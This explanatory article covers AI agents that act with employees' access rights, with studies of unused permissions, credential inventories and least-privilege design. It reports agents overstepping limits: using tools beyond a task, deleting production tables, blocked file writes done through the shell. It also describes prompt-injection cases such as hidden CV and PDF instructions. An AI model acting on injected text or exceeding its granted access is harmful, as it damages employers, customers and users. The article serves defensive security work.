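# AI agents on work computers: what they can do with a user's access rights, and how to limit it

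## How an agent comes to hold a user's access rights

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and credentials that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. For example, an agent on an employee's laptop can total last month's supplier invoices by searching the mailbox, opening the attachments and writing a spreadsheet. It needs access to the mail and files, and it usually gets that access by working with the user's own files, logins and tokens. A company that lets agents onto staff computers therefore has to know what those logins and tokens give access to, and what could lead an agent to misuse them. Much of the vocabulary for both problems comes from work on shared computers in the 1970s and 1980s.

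### Accounts, permissions and credentials

An account is the record that a computer or online service uses to identify a user. An employee has one for the laptop and typically several more for services such as email, shared files and the customer database. Administrators give each account permissions, which are authorised operations on resources, such as reading one folder or writing to one code repository. To use these permissions, a person presents a credential, which can be a password, a key, a token or a session cookie. A token is a string of characters that a service issues in place of a password. A website leaves a session cookie in the browser after login so that the user doesn't have to type the password again on every page. Credentials work for whoever holds them, so a website that receives a valid session cookie will normally serve the request whether a person or a program sent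 it.

When someone logs on, Windows checks the password and creates an access token, which lists the user's account, groups and privileges and is unrelated to the tokens used by online services. Every process (a running program) that Windows executes for that user has a copy, according to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, and by default Windows checks this copy when the process tries to open a protected file. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains that the programs a user starts inherit their copies from the desktop, which is their parent process. An AI agent opened from the desktop therefore starts with the same rights as a calculator or mail client that the same person opens there.

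When an administrator logs on, Windows creates two tokens, a standard one and one with administrative privileges, and it starts ordinary programs with the standard one. A program that needs administrative privileges triggers a prompt, where an administrator has to give consent and a standard user has to enter an administrator's credentials. This protects system settings and files but does little to protect the user's documents, because a program can read, change or delete them with standard rights and without a prompt.

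This arrangement is called ambient authority, meaning that a program has permissions merely because of the account it runs under. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and uses Unix file access as an example. A program requests a file by name, without presenting a credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account.

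### What an agent adds to a program

Ambient authority has been tolerable on office computers partly because most programs use little of it. A mail client may have the right to delete every document its user owns, but its developers wrote no code to do that. The right goes unused unless the program has a flaw or an attacker manages to run their own code.

An agent has no fixed repertoire of actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the software developer Simon Willison's definition, under which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a calendar or sending a message. To start the loop, the software around the model, known as the runtime, assembles a text from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, stored notes about the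 user and the user's request. The model then produces output from that text. If the output is a tool call, the runtime carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

The model picks each action at run time, partly on the basis of text that came in during the task. Pirch and colleagues point out that this holds even for "skills", the written guides that users install to teach an agent a procedure, because the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the other text the model receives. Many agents can run shell commands, the typed instructions by which a user can operate most of a computer. An agent with that single tool can attempt nearly anything the account allows.

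Agents increasingly find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A company that puts its ticketing system behind an MCP server (a program that offers tools in the standard form) can connect it to any agent that supports the protocol. The model relies on the server's descriptions to use the tools, and these descriptions go into the same text as everything else the model reads.

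That shared text makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, means placing instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. He wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn colleagues against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token (here, a fragment of a word) from all the text so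 far, including both instructions and data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to its user's instructions or by marking off outside content, but neither method creates a firm boundary, and David C thinks there may never be one.

Much of an agent's usefulness comes from acting on what it reads, so forbidding this would not help much. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that a user has told to summarise an entry in an issue tracker. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and reads both, as the user would have wanted. A prompt injection also works by getting the agent to act on what it reads. The researchers argue that the two cases differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents are poor at identifying the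 source.

### Four ways an agent gets authority

In the simplest arrangement, the agent runs as a process under the user's account. If an accountant installs a desktop agent to sort the Downloads folder, the agent starts with the accountant's rights, so it could also open the payroll folder. Pirch and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, as working across local files, shell commands, email, calendars and web services, for which users also give it account credentials.

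Other agents act in the user's logged-in browser. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a developer who asks a browser agent to post a comment saying that an issue is finished in GitLab, a service for hosting code and tracking work on it. The agent opens the page and types the comment, which GitLab receives under the developer's session. The task requires only one page and one comment box, but the session covers everything the developer can do in GitLab. The same browser may also be logged in to the developer's bank and the personnel system.

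An agent can also hold a delegated token for an online service. For example, when a manager connects a scheduling assistant to the company calendar, a consent screen lists the actions the assistant would be allowed to take. If the manager approves, the service issues a token for those actions. The permissions a token carries are called its scope. If the scope is limited to the calendar, the assistant cannot use that token to read the manager's mail, so delegation can be much narrower than a shared browser session. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) discusses such "on-behalf-of" tokens for agents in the cloud. They keep an agent within the permissions of the person it is working for and preserve a record of who that was, but a company has to build the systems to issue and manage them, and narrow scopes can hinder the work.

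Finally, an agent may have its own account, known as an agent identity. A common example is a helpdesk agent that logs in to the ticketing system under its own name. Administrators can give such an agent less access than any employee has, or more. Goel describes an in-house assistant whose company credentials give it access to proprietary source code across the organisation. An employee without access to a repository can get its contents by asking the assistant.

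Real agents mix these arrangements. A desktop agent that starts with only the user's file permissions may find a cloud token in one of the files, which would let it act in the cloud too. An agent's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool it can reach, and this can exceed the permissions on its own account.

### Least privilege

The standard rule for how much authority a program should have comes from a 1975 survey, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and they added that it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. They were thinking of faults as much as of attackers, so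 the rule applies to an agent that misunderstands its user as well as to one that an outsider has misled.

Ordinary laptops follow the rule badly because, as Miller and colleagues explain, systems that control access by lists of users treat the account as the smallest unit. Two programs that one person runs therefore have the same rights, however different their jobs. Windows can start a process with a restricted copy of the user's token, but someone has to choose to use this function and know which rights the program can do without.

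With agents, that last piece of knowledge is hard to get. An Android app has a mostly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can check the list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no set task until the user states one, and that the task changes with the user's next sentence. The agent that commented on issue 745 needed to write in one box. If the developer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs to read the page and should no longer be able to write at all. Some part of the system has to work out the new permissions from a line of ordinary English, possibly after the agent has already read text from strangers.

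Surplus permissions are also less likely to go unused when an agent holds them. Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, including the shell, and assigned it work that required only reading and writing files. In four of ten runs, the agent used more powerful tools than the work required, with no attacker involved. Ten runs with one older model can't establish a rate for agents in general, but they show that an agent may use a permission simply because it is available.

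### The confused deputy

An outsider who lacks a permission can sometimes get a program that has it to act for them. Such a program is called a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short note about an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

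Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was stored in a directory named SYSX, and customers could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's staff also had the compiler write statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in SYSX. Customers had no right to write there, so the staff gave the compiler itself a licence to write to files in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL. One customer learned the name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

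Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Banning only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct until the staff added the licence.

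According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and no way to state which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and other things besides files needed protecting. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to BILL would have no ticket for that file to give the compiler.

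Goel's in-house assistant fits this story closely, since the person giving the orders lacks the permission. So does a demonstration by the security company Quarkslab, which built a medical chatbot with a tool for fetching patient records by number. A logged-in patient could get someone else's record by asking for it. Instructing the model to serve only the current patient stopped the direct request but not an order hidden in an uploaded document. Changing the tool to take the patient's number from the login session, regardless of what the model supplied, fixed the problem.

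On a laptop, unlike in Hardy's case, the person who starts the agent is entitled to everything it touches, and the one who lacks authority is a third party, such as the sender of an email or the author of a web page. Hardy's customer could misdirect the program through only one field, and only into writing a file in one directory, whereas any sentence an agent reads can misdirect it into using any of its tools, so there is no single field to guard. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and holds that the risk can only be reduced, not eliminated as it can be with the classic confused deputy.

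Quarkslab, by contrast, treats the confused deputy as an ordinary authorisation flaw with a standard fix. That is right for the chatbot, where each patient should see only one record and the tool can enforce that limit. It works less well for an agent with its user's own rights, because the user might legitimately want any action those rights allow. SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to summarise a PDF but follows hidden instructions in it to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. Every credential is valid and every check passes, because the checks establish who is making the request but not whether anyone asked for the action. David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For an agent that uses an employee's rights,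 the possible damage depends first on how much access the employee already had.

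## Measuring the excess access users already hold

Most employees have more access than their work needs, which security staff call over-provisioning. A company can measure the excess more easily before an agent starts using an employee's account. After that, the logs record the agent's actions under the employee's name, so a permission that only the agent has used looks like one the employee needs.

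### How access builds up

Suppose an employee moves from sales support to finance. The new manager asks for access to the accounting system on the first day, because the employee can't work without it. Nobody asks to remove the sales access, because keeping it causes no trouble. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) recommends revoking all of a person's high-risk permissions when they change roles, but someone has to remember to do it.

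Shortcuts also give users access they don't need. An administrator may set up a new account by copying a colleague's, including any access the colleague has kept from earlier jobs. Someone gets administrator rights to install one program and still has them a year later. A team opens a folder to the whole department for a project, and people keep saving documents there without knowing who can read them. Security staff call this gradual build-up privilege sprawl.

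Coarse roles can give many people excess access at once. A role is a named bundle of permissions that an administrator assigns in one step. Salesforce, which makes a widely used customer database, recommends giving each user a minimal bundle, called a profile, and adding separate permission sets for particular duties. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), companies usually put most permissions into the profile instead. As they add workflows, they add permissions to the profile, and everyone who has it gets them. Finding a narrower bundle also takes work. BetaNews' *Identity and permissions present a major security challenge* reports an average of nearly 700 groups for every 1,000 users, based on data from the identity-security company Veza.

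Excess access rarely causes complaints. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) argues that it persists because the people who have it hardly ever use it.

### The Oso and Cyera study

In March 2026 the security companies Oso and Cyera published a study of 2.4 million workers, who held 3.6 billion permissions in business applications, or about 1,500 each. Oso's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that the workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days.

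Oso's *The World Is Overpermissioned. That's a Problem for AI Agents* (2026) defines a permission as one action on one type of resource, such as editing sales records. Its example is a sales operations manager who has eight permissions. Over 90 days she views 15 of the 500 records in the system and edits three. She has used two of her eight permissions, or 25%, but opened only 3% of the records. Oso therefore counted records separately and found that workers accessed 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. It also found that 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data and that 13% could reach regulated data, such as health and financial records. Cyera's account applies the 31% to regulated data, which must be an error if only 13% could reach such data.

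Much of the unused access belongs to people who never open the application. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers took any action during the 90 days, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. For someone who works in an application, 83% is therefore a better estimate of the unused share than 96%. Unused accounts are also easier to deal with, because an administrator can remove the user's access to the whole application.

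The study shows that people didn't use these permissions in one 90-day period, but it doesn't show that the permissions were unnecessary. The companies observed behaviour without testing what would break if access were removed, so Cyera's statement that a company can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing" goes beyond this evidence. The study also measured workers, not agents, and Oso labels its comparison with an agent that reads every reachable record in seconds as illustrative.

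Both companies sell remedies. Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) says Oso's software narrows agents' permissions and Cyera's platform controls what data AI can reach. Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, was looking for this result. In *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, he recalls promising to shave his head if users turned out not to have far more access than they use. The companies sampled already pay for tools to manage access, and Neray thinks the average company is almost certainly worse. That is plausible, but companies may also buy such tools because their permissions are unusually complicated.

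A count of permissions does not measure how much harm a user could do. In Salesforce, "View All Data" lets its holder read every record in the company's system, and "Modify All Data" adds the power to change and delete them. An employee who loses a hundred minor permissions but keeps "Modify All Data" can do almost as much damage as before. Counts also depend heavily on what they include, so they are comparable only when made by the same method. The Veza data that BetaNews describes come to roughly 1,400 permissions per employee, while a later Veza report gives an average of 96,000 entitlements per identity, a term that covers programs as well as people.

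### Two older figures

Oso says its study is, to its knowledge, the first on how people use permissions in production. Microsoft had already published similar figures, since at least 2021, for cloud infrastructure, the rented servers and storage on which companies run their software. In Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021), more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft (2023) announced the better-known figure, that identities use only 1% of their permissions. It comes from the 2023 report, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments and promotes Microsoft's own product for managing permissions.

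That 1% describes programs more than people, since programs outnumbered human users ten to one. Over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days. More than half of identities were "super admins" with access to everything, and the cloud platforms had over 40,000 permissions, so a super admin who used 400 of them in a quarter would still be at 1%. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) puts the share at 2% for 2023, and only 34.5 million of the 209 million identities it covers were human. Neither report gives much idea of how much access office workers leave unused in their mail, files and business applications.

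Parkinson and colleagues cite the 1% alongside a finding that 99.8% of the GitHub workflows in one study had too many privileges. A workflow is an automated procedure that, for example, tests a program whenever a developer changes its code. The finding comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022), in which Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 code repositories, which they found through activity records up to July 2021. They counted a workflow as over-privileged if it could write to its repository as well as read it.

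GitHub gave workflows write access by default, and the 99.8% are the workflows that kept this default. Only about 900, or 0.2%, used the setting that changes it, which GitHub (2021) had introduced that April, three months before the data ended. The researchers also found their repositories by looking for activity from GitHub's automation account, so some of the workflows presumably did need more than read access.

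In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for new organisations but left existing ones unchanged (GitHub, 2023). *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows had no explicit permissions, so their access depended on the repository's default. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) used a stricter test, comparing the permissions of each job (a part of a workflow) with what its individual steps need, and classed 46.3% of 12,915 jobs in popular repositories as over-privileged. These percentages measure different things and don't form a trend, but they suggest that a company should check its default roles early, because one bad default can account for nearly all of the excess.

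Averages can also mislead. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) measured 789 small cloud applications and inferred the minimum permissions each one needed from how its functions interact. The applications had been granted a mean of 683 permissions and needed a mean of 2.4, but the medians were 9 and 1. Wildcards, which grant every matching action at once, push up the mean. This method of inference suits software, whose needs follow from its code, but a company has to work out an employee's needs from the record of what that person did.

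### Administrator rights and shared files

The cloud and GitHub figures leave out two kinds of excess that matter on a work computer. One is local administrator rights, which let a user install software, change security settings and open other people's files on the same machine. In the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 73% of businesses reported restricting administrator rights. About a quarter did not report doing so, and the figure doesn't measure how many employees still have these rights at the businesses that do. Cyera found that some companies had made nearly 30% of their users administrators, compared with about 5% at most companies, but this was in Salesforce, not on laptops. A company can get its own figure by listing the members of the local administrators group on every machine.

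The other is files that too many people can open, and the evidence on these is thinner. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the software vendor Syskit in which only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. The study counted reviews rather than overshared files, but it suggests that most of these organisations had deployed agents without knowing what their staff could open.

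### Comparing granted with used access

To measure excess access, a company needs a list of the permissions each account has and a record of which ones it used. The unused access is the permissions granted to an account minus those it used during a given period. For example, a hypothetical bookkeeper who moved from sales support to finance two years ago might have 200 permissions, some of them left over from the old job.

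The administrator exports the bookkeeper's permissions from the company directory, the file server, the business applications and the laptop. Most of them come through groups, so the administrator lists each group's individual permissions and keeps the group's name beside them, because how a permission is removed later depends on the group it came from.

The administrator checks each permission against the usage logs, looking for an action by the same account on the same resource. Over the last 90 days, the bookkeeper used 24 of the 200 permissions, or 12%.

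Ninety days is a common choice for the period of logs to examine. Oso and Microsoft both used it, and *Automatically reducing privilege for access control policies*, by researchers at Amazon, gives it as an example for narrowing a program's permissions. The Amazon method assumes that a program should have only the permissions it used during that period. A person's work is less regular than a program's. The bookkeeper closes the accounts in January and helps the auditors in March, so logs from June to August miss both. Using twelve months of logs raises the number of permissions used from 24 to 33. The administrator can test a period's length by building the reduced list of permissions from the first nine months and checking whether it would have blocked anything in the last three.

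*Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) points out that logs give only a lower bound on the permissions people should have, so even a full year of logs does not settle what someone needs. The bookkeeper needs two permissions to stand in for the payroll manager, but didn't use them this year because the manager was never away. The file server logs changes but not reads, so 15 read permissions also look unused. When the administrator asks, the bookkeeper reports regularly opening five of these folders. With these seven permissions included, there are 40 to keep and 160 to remove.

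| Source of the permissions | Granted | Needed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance group | 60 | 32 | 28 |
| All-staff groups | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Old sales support group | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Copied from a colleague's account | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| One-off grants, including administrator rights on the laptop | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 160 |

Logs can also overstate how much access an employee needs. A program that synchronises folders in the background can make a permission look used when the employee has never opened the files. An employee who looks up colleagues' salaries out of curiosity also leaves a record of use, but that record is a reason to remove the permission.

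**Ranking excess access.** Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. They proposed these for pricing an agent's requests and concede that the absolute values are arbitrary, but the order is useful for ranking excess access. The weights deliberately leave out confidentiality, so the administrator also rates each resource's sensitivity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the weight by that rating. The right to change suppliers' bank details, which the bookkeeper got with the colleague's copied permissions, scores 9 (3 for writing times 3 for sensitivity). Reading old staff newsletters scores 1.

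Some of the formula's scores need correcting by hand. Exporting the whole customer list counts as reading, so it scores 3, the same as editing the lunch rota. Oso lists export with modification and deletion among the permissions to restrict first, and scoring the export as a write would raise it to 9.

Taking the bookkeeper out of the old sales group removes 70 permissions at once. An administrator removes the 20 copied permissions and the ten one-off grants one at a time, starting with the highest scores. Suspending a permission before deleting it, and keeping a record, is safer because the helpdesk can restore it quickly if the bookkeeper turns out to need it. Microsoft recommends granting powerful permissions that someone needs only occasionally, such as the two for payroll, on request and for a limited time.

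The other 60 surplus permissions are harder to remove because they come through the finance and all-staff groups. Leaving the finance group would cut off 32 permissions the bookkeeper needs for the job, and colleagues may use the ones the bookkeeper doesn't. The administrator can remove permissions that no member of a group uses, but removing the rest requires splitting the group. *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018) describes the choice as a balance between the risk of granting too much and the effort of correcting grants that are too small. A company might reasonably split the finance group to separate payment approval from routine bookkeeping, but leave everyone with access to the newsletters.

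## Working out what an agent can do with a user's rights

Removing unneeded permissions from an employee's account limits what an agent can do with it, but the list of remaining permissions doesn't show everything the agent can do. An agent on a bookkeeper's laptop might find a browser window logged in to the payroll service, or a colleague's password in a spreadsheet. The agent can use both, even though the colleague's access isn't on the bookkeeper's list.

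Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority more precisely, as the set of operation–resource pairs it can bring about at a given time. Reading the invoices folder is one such pair, and deleting it is another. A pair counts even if a different program carries out the operation. The set grows when the user logs in to a service and shrinks when a session expires, so an inspection straight after a restart will find fewer pairs than the agent could use by mid-afternoon.

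Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, use "effective authority" in nearly the same way and add a limit. It is broader than an account's permissions but narrower than everything the agent's tools advertise, because it excludes operations that a control reliably blocks. Not every control is that reliable. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found access checks in individual tools but not around the whole process. A file write that the file tool blocked still succeeded through the shell, so a rule in the file tool alone doesn't reduce effective authority.

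### Granted, used, reachable and needed permissions

The previous section compared the permissions a user was granted with the ones the user exercised. Agents add two more sets, the permissions within the agent's reach and the ones its current task needs. For the bookkeeper, the hypothetical numbers might look like this:

| Set | What it contains | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | Everything administrators gave the bookkeeper's accounts | 200 |
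| Used | What the bookkeeper exercised in twelve months | 33 |
| Reachable | The agent's effective authority on this laptop | 220 |
| Needed | What the agent's current task requires | 3 |

Over-provisioning is measured from logs as the number of permissions granted minus the number used, which here is 167. The agent's excess is the number of permissions it can reach minus the number its task needs. To total last month's supplier invoices, the agent has to read some mail, read one folder and write one spreadsheet, so its excess is 217.

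The bookkeeper has 200 permissions, but the agent can use 220. Five of the bookkeeper's permissions release payments, and the accounting system requires a code from the bookkeeper's phone each time, so the agent can't use those five on its own. That leaves 195. The browser also has a saved password for an administrator account that a former colleague set up on a supplier portal, which adds 25 permissions.

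If the company now removes the 160 surplus permissions it found in the review, the agent's reach falls to 60 and its excess falls by about three-quarters, to 57. Of those 57, 25 belong to the supplier portal, which the review missed. The bookkeeper needs the other 32 for other work, so trimming an account to fit a person's job still leaves the agent with far more permissions than any one task needs.

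The set of permissions an agent needs is the hardest to write down because it depends on how the agent does the task. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a report that an agent could draft locally from approved records or produce by sending the same records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan are still excessive, because the first plan discloses nothing. A company should therefore base permissions on the least intrusive plan that would do the job.

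A tool's name is usually too broad a description of what a task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also considers whether the current step requires the tool, which object or recipient the agent uses it on, how much data comes back, and how much authority passes to a sub-agent (a helper the main agent starts). For the invoice task, "read mail" is too broad and "read attachments in last month's messages from suppliers" is about right. Li and colleagues found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions, so the authority passed to them matters in practice.

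Users rarely spell out all the limits of a task. Salomon and colleagues suggest assembling them from the user's instructions, work tickets, company policy and approved exceptions. This evidence can support an action, contradict it or leave it unclear whether the action is allowed. They suggest having someone review the unclear cases rather than treating them as violations.

### Credentials the user has forgotten

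An agent can often reach more than its user realizes, because credentials stay on disk after people forget them. A developer might save a key in a settings file while trying out a cloud service, then move to another project. Two years later, an agent searching the folder for something else can come across the forgotten file.

The best data on this come from Shai-Hulud 2, a late-2025 attack that spread through the software supply chain and collected secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) from the machines it reached. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* covers 6,943 compromised machines, on which the company found 33,185 different secrets, with 294,842 occurrences in total. It found more than ten secrets on 44% of the machines and more than 100 on 5%.

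SC Media reports that 3,760 of the 33,185 secrets, about 11%, still worked when GitGuardian analysed them. Some owners had probably revoked theirs by then, so the share that worked on the day of the attack may have been higher. The attack that compromised these machines was aimed at software development, and an accountant's laptop would presumably hold fewer secrets.

According to The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that 64% still worked four years later. Companies often leave such credentials in place because replacing them could break systems that depend on them.

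Parkinson and colleagues propose a central service that issues an agent's permissions, but they acknowledge that it can measure only the authority it has issued. The agent may also have credentials left inside tools or tokens that a tool server kept. A company directory has the same limitation, so someone has to look at the laptop itself.

### An inventory for two laptops

An administrator can take the inventory at the user's desk, with the user logged in to everything they normally have open. The inventory should list each credential's name, owner, expiry date and permissions, but not the secret itself, because an agent that finds the file could use the secret.

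Single sign-on, listed in the table below, lets an employee log in once with the company's identity provider and then open many applications without entering another password. SSH keys, also in the table, are files that developers use to log in to servers.

| What to look for | How to find it | What it gives access to |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Browse from the user's account, including network drives and synchronised cloud folders | Documents, and any passwords or keys in them |
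| Browser sessions | The browser's saved passwords and site data, and each service's page of active sessions | Everything the account can do on that site |
| Single sign-on | The identity provider's list of applications for that user | All of those applications, including ones the user never opens |
| Cloud credentials | Settings folders of cloud command-line tools, and settings files inside projects | Servers, storage and databases |
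| Code-hosting tokens | The service's token page, and the credential store that Git uses | Repositories, and often their settings |
| SSH keys | The SSH folder, and the helper program that keeps unlocked keys in memory | Every server that accepts the key |
| Connected tools | The agent's settings, and each online service's list of connected apps | Whatever the tool's own token allows |
| Control of other applications | Accessibility and automation settings on a Mac; on Windows, the programs running with the user's rights | Whatever the user could do in those applications |

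**The developer laptop.** Much of a developer's access comes from credentials stored in files. The security company Pluto Security lists cached cloud credentials, settings for Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many servers), the helpers that supply Git with passwords, and keys in project settings files. A file's name rarely shows what its key allows, so the administrator has to check with the service that issued the key. GitHub makes this easy for some tokens by listing their scopes in its replies to requests, as its *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains.

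SSH keys are harder to trace. The key is on the laptop, but each server has its own list of the keys it accepts, so the administrator has to search the servers or ask the team that runs them. A passphrase protects a key only until the user unlocks it. After that, the helper program that holds the key normally lets any program running under the same account use it.

The inventory should note combinations as well as single items, because an approval setting and a credential that each look harmless in a list can be dangerous together. Salomon and colleagues describe three developers who had turned off their coding agents' requests for approval because the interruptions slowed them down. Their development machines also held credentials for the production databases that the business ran on. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted production tables. These were temporary tables that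 the developers had recently created, and the company lost no data, but no control would have stopped the agents from deleting important tables. The account is anonymised and comes from a security company, so it can't show how common this is.

**The office laptop.** The bookkeeper's laptop has few keys but many open sessions. Single sign-on extends an agent's reach the most, because it covers applications the bookkeeper has stopped using or never used. An agent that controls the browser could open these without a new login, unless the application requires a further check.

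The inventory should list the mailbox separately, because many services send password-reset links by email. An agent that can read the mail may be able to get into accounts whose credentials aren't stored on the laptop. Similarly, an agent that can control other applications can click and type in an unlocked password manager and use the passwords in it. On a Mac, the user must approve this kind of control and can see a list of the programs that have it. Windows has no equivalent list, and programs running with the same rights can generally send each other clicks and keystrokes.

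Both laptops will have connected tools, and the settings files for those tools often contain their tokens. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets exposed in the MCP configuration files it studied. The inventory should record each token's permissions, because the tool's description may cover only a small part of them.

### The tools behind one GitHub token

A GitHub token can give an agent far more access than its task needs. Fine-grained personal access tokens can be limited to chosen repositories and operations, but classic ones have broad scopes. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* warns that a classic token covers all the repositories the user can access in their organisations, as well as all their personal ones.

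Parkinson and colleagues consider a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server, using a classic token with the "repo" scope. They count about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. GitHub's documentation for the June version of the server (GitHub, 2026) lists the scope each tool requires. According to that list, the token makes 39 tools available on the default settings, 23 for reading and 16 for writing. Some of the writing tools can change or delete files, merge code or close issues.

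Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the open issues in one repository. The agent needs one tool to list the issues and another to read them, and it needs to use them only in that repository.

An agent's effective authority is the set of operations it can perform on particular resources, so measuring it means multiplying tools by repositories. Thirty of the 39 tools act on a single named repository, and half of those can write. If the developer can write to 50 repositories, the agent has 30 × 50 = 1,500 combinations of tool and repository, of which 750 can change something. The task needs two combinations. The agent also has the other nine tools, which do things like search across GitHub or create a repository.

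Even 1,500 is too low if the agent can read the token. The "repo" scope also allows managing a repository's collaborators and its webhooks, which send notices of activity to an outside address. The MCP server has no tools for changing either, but an agent with a shell may be able to get the token and send requests directly to GitHub, which suggests storing the token in an environment variable (a setting that programs can read) or a settings file. The agent still couldn't delete a whole repository, because that requires a separate scope.

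A tool list can also overstate what an agent can do. In January, GitHub (2026) changed the server to hide tools that a classic token can't use. With a fine-grained token, the server still shows all the tools, and GitHub refuses any requests the token doesn't allow. An agent with a fine-grained token for reading issues in one repository would appear to have dozens of tools but could use only a few. To find out what an agent can do, an administrator has to check the token's permissions and where the token is stored.

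### The argument that agents add no new privilege

An agent that works with its user's credentials can take only actions the user could have taken, so a company that already trusts the user might conclude that the agent adds no risk. *AI Agents Security*, a blog post about building agents into business software, argues that if an agent has only its user's access, there is "no damage the agent can cause that the user cannot also cause". Cosgrove (2026) makes a similar argument in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, a TechRadar opinion piece, but holds that agents amplify the existing risks.

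The blog post's main example is an online shop whose agent can see the current customer's invoices and the product catalogue, and must go through the shop's normal checks to add anything to the basket. A customer can't use the agent to see another customer's orders, because it has no access to them. The argument holds in this case, since the design protects the shop and its other customers regardless of what anyone types. Quarkslab repaired its medical chatbot on the same principle.

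This approach doesn't protect the customer who uses the agent. A reader objected in the comments that hidden instructions in a shared prompt could make the agent buy gift cards for a stranger. The author replied that this was a risk to the user rather than to the system, much as a bank isn't at fault when a caller tricks a customer into paying. A later comment pointed out that some users are inside the system, such as a bank's own representative, a personnel department, or a developer with temporary access to production. Employees with work laptops are users of this kind. When an agent misuses an employee's rights, the employer and its customers bear much of the loss, so a risk to the user is also a risk to the system.

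The premise is also sometimes false. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and passes the request to another agent that has it. The second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction and does something the user had no right to do. With forgotten credentials, the premise is true only in a technical sense. The bookkeeper could have used the former colleague's password for the supplier portal, but would first have had to know about it.

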